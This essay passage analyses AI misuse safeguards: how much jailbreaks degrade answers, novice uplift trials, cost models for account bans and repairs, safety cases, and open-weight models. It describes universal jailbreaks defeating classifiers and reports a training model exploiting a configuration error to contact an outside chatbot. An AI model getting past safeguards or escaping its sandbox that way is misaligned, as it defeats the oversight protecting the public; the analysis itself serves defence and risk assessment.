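In Wilkening's missile defence model, every leak is a warhead that reaches its target. An answer that leaks through an AI's safeguards may be wrong, and the jailbreak can make it worse because the AI has to deal with the attacker's disguise as well as the question. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks degraded Claude Opus 4's answers. Both attacks were of a kind that had defeated the oldest classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack left only about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second left about half. An attacker using the first method would have got past the safeguards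 but received little of value.

Defenders can't count on such losses. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks reduced a model's usefulness by up to 91%, and that more capable models lost at least as much as weaker ones. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion a year later with newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers rather than academic papers, on Claude models using five sets of biology and other science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of phrasing the task and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

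When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7% and still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models lose less partly because many of the attacks disguise the request in a code, which stronger models are better at reading. A safeguard that forces attackers to use elaborate disguises therefore loses some of its value with each new generation of models.

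The average loss over all 28 jailbreaks matters less than the loss from those that also get past the classifiers. Most of the 28 almost never did. Some elaborate ones got past more than half the time but lowered the model's score by about a third. The automated attack that defeated the classifier on nearly every request lowered the score by less than 5%, and making it better at evading the classifier did not increase the loss. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

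Small losses can still add up over a long project. Suppose a project needs 30 correct answers, and a model answers correctly 90% of the time. If the attacker can't spot mistakes, the chance that all 30 answers are right is about 4%. A 7.7% loss lowers the model's accuracy to about 83% and that chance to 0.4%. An attacker who can check the answers, or ask again and compare, would suffer much less, which favours people who already have some expertise.

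The evidence on longer tasks is mixed. Performance fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall, by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that takes little reasoning. In a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing fell by an average of 40%. But Penligent reports that the jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6 seemed to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

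### What a novice can do with them

A correct answer is useful only to someone who can act on it. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a leading AI model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about 54% in the AI group.

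Carrying out instructions is harder than writing them, but AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model. It says those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though persistence could explain this, since people who keep working at an experiment also tend to ask more questions about it.

A randomised trial avoids that problem. Hong and colleagues ran one with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that a leaked answer at the time helped a beginner much less than scores on written questions imply.

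The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. If 10% of novices could complete the tasks unaided and AI doubled this to 20%, a trial with 153 people in two equal groups would miss the difference more often than not. The models are also more than a year old, and the trial gives little evidence about trained biologists, who need less help in the laboratory and can recognise a bad answer.

It also doesn't carry over to cyberattacks, where an AI agent can perform many of the steps itself. The universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on such tasks. A leak there can be finished work rather than advice that somebody still has to follow, which makes it much more like a warhead.

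## What do account bans, repairs and alternative models change?

The formula for repeated attempts makes success certain because it puts no limit on the number of attempts. Developers can impose a limit by banning attackers' accounts. They can also repair each hole an attacker finds, so the attacker has to start searching again. Neither measure affects someone who can get the same help from another model.

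### Fifty-one accounts

Suppose each attempt gets past the stack with probability s = 0.001, and each failed attempt leads the developer to ban the account with probability b = 0.05. An attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time. It fails and brings a ban with probability 0.999 × 0.05, or just under 5%. Otherwise it fails without a ban, and the attacker tries again from the same position. Those harmless failures don't affect which of the other two outcomes comes first, so

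chance that an account succeeds before its ban = s / [s + (1 − s)b] = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.0196

About 2% of accounts succeed, so an attacker who keeps opening new ones needs about 51 on average (1/0.0196). The number varies widely by chance, so half of attackers would need 35 accounts or fewer, while one in 20 would need more than 150.

Each account lasts about 20 attempts, so 51 accounts make about 1,000 attempts, the same number an attacker would need if nobody were banned. Bans don't reduce the number of attempts needed, but they add the cost of new identities. If an attempt costs c and a new identity costs I, the average cost of one success is approximately

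(c + b × I) / s + I

The table uses ten cents for each attempt.

| Price of a new identity | Cost if 1 attempt in 1,000 leaks | Cost if 1 in 10,000 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $1,000 |
| $1 | $151 | $1,500 |
| $10 | $610 | $6,000 |
| $100 | $5,200 | $51,000 |
| $1,000 | $51,000 | $502,000 |

With a $10 identity and a leak rate of one in 1,000, making the filter ten times better would raise the attacker's cost to $6,000, and making identities ten times more expensive would raise it to $5,200. Once an identity costs much more than $2 (the price of an attempt divided by the chance of a ban), the attacker's cost is close to b × I / s, which is the chance of a ban times the price of an identity, divided by the leak rate. Doubling the price of an identity, doubling the chance of a ban and halving the leak rate then all have about the same effect. Bans add almost nothing to the attacker's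 cost if a new account needs only a free email address.

Raising the chance of a ban also puts honest users at greater risk of losing their accounts, because they get refusals too. If each refusal carried a 5% chance of a ban, a virologist with ten refused questions would have a 40% chance of losing the account.

Bans are also much weaker against a reusable jailbreak. An attacker who needs 30 separate lucky leaks would go through about 1,500 accounts. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak needs about 51 accounts to find it and hardly any more to use it, because later attempts rarely fail.

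### When the developer can link accounts

The figure of 51 assumes that the developer can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. Each new account starts with a clean record, while the attacker keeps everything learned from the old ones. Retrying takes more effort than before, but the number of retries is still unlimited.

Suppose instead that after each ban there is a probability q that the developer recognises the attacker and blocks every later account, perhaps from payment details or a pattern of behaviour. If a is the 0.0196 chance that one account succeeds, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

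a / [1 − (1 − a)(1 − q)]

| Chance that a ban shuts the attacker out for good | Attacker's chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

With even a 1% chance of recognition, a third of attackers never succeed, however patient they are. An extra filter can't do this, because it only lengthens the search.

Linking can also expose other accounts the attacker has open at the same time. This matters most against operations like the resale network Anthropic described. But banning everyone linked to that network would also have cut off some people whose worst offence was using an unauthorised reseller.

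### Time to find a hole, time to close it

Repairs limit how long an attacker can use a success. If a new hole takes F days to find and the developer takes R days to detect and close it, the stack alternates between closed and open periods, and

share of time open = R / (F + R)

If attackers take 30 days to find a hole and defenders take three to close it, the stack is open 3/33 of the time, or about 9%. Making the stack ten times as hard to break would not reduce that share if repairs also took ten times as long. If ten teams searched independently and shared what they found, they might find the first hole after about three days instead of 30, and the stack would be open half the time if repairs still took three days.

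Repairing a safeguard after an attack resembles shoot-look-shoot, in which missile defenders check the result of the first shot before firing again. The filter is the first shot, the developer's search for requests that got through is the look, and the repair is the second shot. But a second interceptor can still destroy the warhead that the first one missed, while a repair only stops later requests that use the same hole, because an answer can't be taken back.

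Both methods fail if the defender doesn't notice when an attack gets through. Wilkening gives several reasons to doubt shoot-look-shoot for a small national defence, including the difficulty of reliably assessing the first shot before firing the second. For AI, suppose the developer closes 80% of holes in three days but doesn't notice the other 20% for six months. The average hole stays open for about 38 days, and the stack is open 56% of the time, compared with 9% if every hole were closed in three days. Speeding up the three-day repairs would barely reduce the 38-day average or the 56%.

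Leaks are hard to notice because the live filters have already missed them. The developer has to learn about them another way, such as from a slower classifier, a bounty report or a forum post. If the slower classifier has the same blind spot as the live filter, it will miss them too. Correlated failures therefore affect how long a vulnerability goes unfixed as well as how often requests get through.

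OpenAI has given detailed timings for one incident, which involved a misbehaving model rather than an attacker. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.

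Most of the delay before the job stopped came after the monitors had raised the alarm. OpenAI's central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or an automated system still has to give that order. The company could halt its own training during the repair. Halting a product with more than a billion users would be far harder, so a flaw in a public model is likely to remain exploitable while engineers fix it.

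### Putting bans and repairs into one estimate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer. It considers novices with less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

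The developer first hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Each member works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they fulfil against the hours they spend. Members can take the requests in any order, buy jailbreaks, and try each request repeatedly. This makes their task easier than a real attacker's, so the estimate errs toward overstating the risk.

Bans would interrupt red-teaming, so the developer measures their effect separately. During the main test, the system notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. To determine how much time to add, a second team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks. Neither team can use illegal methods, so experts have to estimate the effect of those. In the example with 51 accounts, an attacker is banned 50 times on average. Those bans add 100 hours to the project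 if replacing an identity takes two hours, and more than three months if it takes two days.

Clymer and colleagues then convert time into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist before giving up. Safeguards change p(t). If a project needs r answers and an attacker could use Q a day from an unguarded model, using all r would take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

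For example, suppose a project succeeds once an attacker has worked on it long enough, and attackers' patience is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days.

| Help available | Days needed | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 | 0.7 |
| Model with safeguards | 180 | 5 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 37 |

Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the risk with the model minus the risk without it. In this example, the safeguards cut uplift from about 36 extra successes per 100 attempts to about four. Any of these attackers could have got through by persisting, but most gave up. The result is sensitive to the red team's estimate that evasion adds 120 days. If it added 60, there would be 14 successes instead of five.

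Clymer and colleagues show how response time matters by simulating a worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk doesn't jump at once, because attackers still have weeks or months of work ahead. In the simulation, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit. The hypothetical developer promises to fix a serious problem or restrict access within one month, which leaves two months to spare. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and the three months depend on the numbers they put into the model.

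The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. That seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes public, since the news could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

For smaller failures, the imaginary developer retrains its models and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It also assumes that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, because the rest of the work takes so long. A universal jailbreak that lasts one day would therefore yield only three useful answers. That assumption is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what to ask next until the previous step has worked. A better-informed attacker could collect a month's answers in an afternoon and still have them after the jailbreak was fixed.

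Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also say that this kind of case is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. Cyberattacks by AI agents are often fast-moving. A developer that needs a month to respond can't rely on the attacker being slow if the model can finish the attacker's project in a day.

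### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases, but its published guidelines address a different danger, that a model might misbehave during a training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

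OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, extends the approach to the whole process from training to release. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use the model for ordinary work and another before its public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they could meet its safety standards. Such a review can stop a badly protected model from being released, but it doesn't by itself combine red-team hours, bans and repair times into an estimate of misuse risk, which Clymer and colleagues do.

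日本時事新聞 reports that AI agents and human investigators at OpenAI look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying its models. They can link accounts by combining evidence from them, as the ban model requires. OpenAI also restricts some capabilities to vetted defenders and researchers, through its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. In the ban model, this vetting makes it harder for an attacker to replace a banned identity.

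The company says it investigates every broken safeguard, whether or not harm followed, and discloses its findings where possible and appropriate. None of this includes a ban rate, the price of a replacement identity or an average repair time, so outsiders can't put actual figures into either model.

Bounty programmes affect both the time to find a vulnerability and the time to notice it. Anthropic's top reward of $25,000 to $35,000 is about the total budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice attacker, so selling a jailbreak to the company should pay at least as well as selling it to one such attacker. A seller could still find several buyers, so the hypothetical developer in the safety case also buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them.

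A repair needs checking as much as a first shot does. After AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was unable to verify this. The fix may well have worked, but blocking the known jailbreaks doesn't show that it also blocks small variations of them. AISI was well placed to look for those because it had found the original jailbreak.

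### Going around the stack

Wilkening lists four kinds of countermeasure to missile defence: overwhelming it, attacking it, improving the missiles, and circumventing it by delivering the weapon by another route. For example, a country could send a warhead by ship. Wilkening's model leaves out circumvention, since no value of k or P(track) describes a warhead that never enters the radar's view.

Attackers can also avoid an AI model's safeguards by using a different model. Their cost is therefore the lower of the cost of breaking the stack and the cost of getting adequate help elsewhere. Raising the cost of breaking the stack from $5,200 to $51,000 makes no difference to someone who can do the job with another company's model for $500. FAR.AI's tests showed that a universal jailbreak for a weakly guarded commercial model can cost less than $100.

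Most of the layered safeguards don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone who runs a model on their own computers can leave out the filters, has no account that can be banned, and can keep using an old copy after the developer repairs a newer one. Safeguards that are part of the model itself, such as leaving dangerous material out of its training data, remain in the downloaded copy. Clymer and colleagues say it is an open question how well that method works, and note that researchers have got around attempts to erase knowledge after training.

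Some developers add few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused none of the test's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

The gap between open-weight models and the leading models depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. It compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

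The gap in cybersecurity seems somewhat larger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of six to seven months. The two recent ranges overlap and come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has started to widen again. Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, against four to six on public ones.

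### What a few months' delay is worth

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that progress in open-weight models has undermined the case for restricting the strongest models. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think such capabilities can be kept from malicious users.

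This question is hard to answer for tasks that open-weight models can already do. Layered safeguards around Claude or GPT can't stop attackers from getting the same help from a model they download for free, although they may still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run a large model.

The argument is weaker for abilities that only the newest models have. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber abilities. Given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to use them against many well-defended systems, without a human directing every step. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar abilities would appear in March or April 2027. If the lag matches the four-month average on Epoch AI's general index, it would appear as early as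 January. Until then, anyone who wants that ability has to get past a developer's safeguards or steal the model.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window", in which defenders can use the new models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. The reasoning doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI, which has an interest in arguing for selling its models to defenders while restricting everyone else. Suppose defenders need four months to fix the flaws that a new model can find. A three-month lead covers three-quarters of that time if the safeguards hold, and none of it if someone publishes a universal jailbreak on the first day. If defenders need a year, the same lead covers a quarter at most.

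The delay also recurs with each generation of models. If open-weight models trail the strongest models by six months, effective safeguards keep attackers six months behind defenders for as long as that gap lasts. A six-month lead matters more when AI improves faster. Banning accounts that collect answers in bulk also helps to preserve the gap, because rival developers can use answers from the strongest models to train their own. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to ban these accounts.

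Defenders gain only if they act in time, which is far from certain. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. A software vulnerability, like a jailbreak, remains usable until the fix reaches the affected system. An AI developer can update a classifier on its own servers for every user at once, whereas software makers have to wait for millions of people to install a fix. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare.

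A few months may be too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine against a biological weapon. The delay still reduces the number of attempts people make with the most capable AI help, which lowers the expected harm in Clymer and colleagues' formula even if defenders don't use the extra time.
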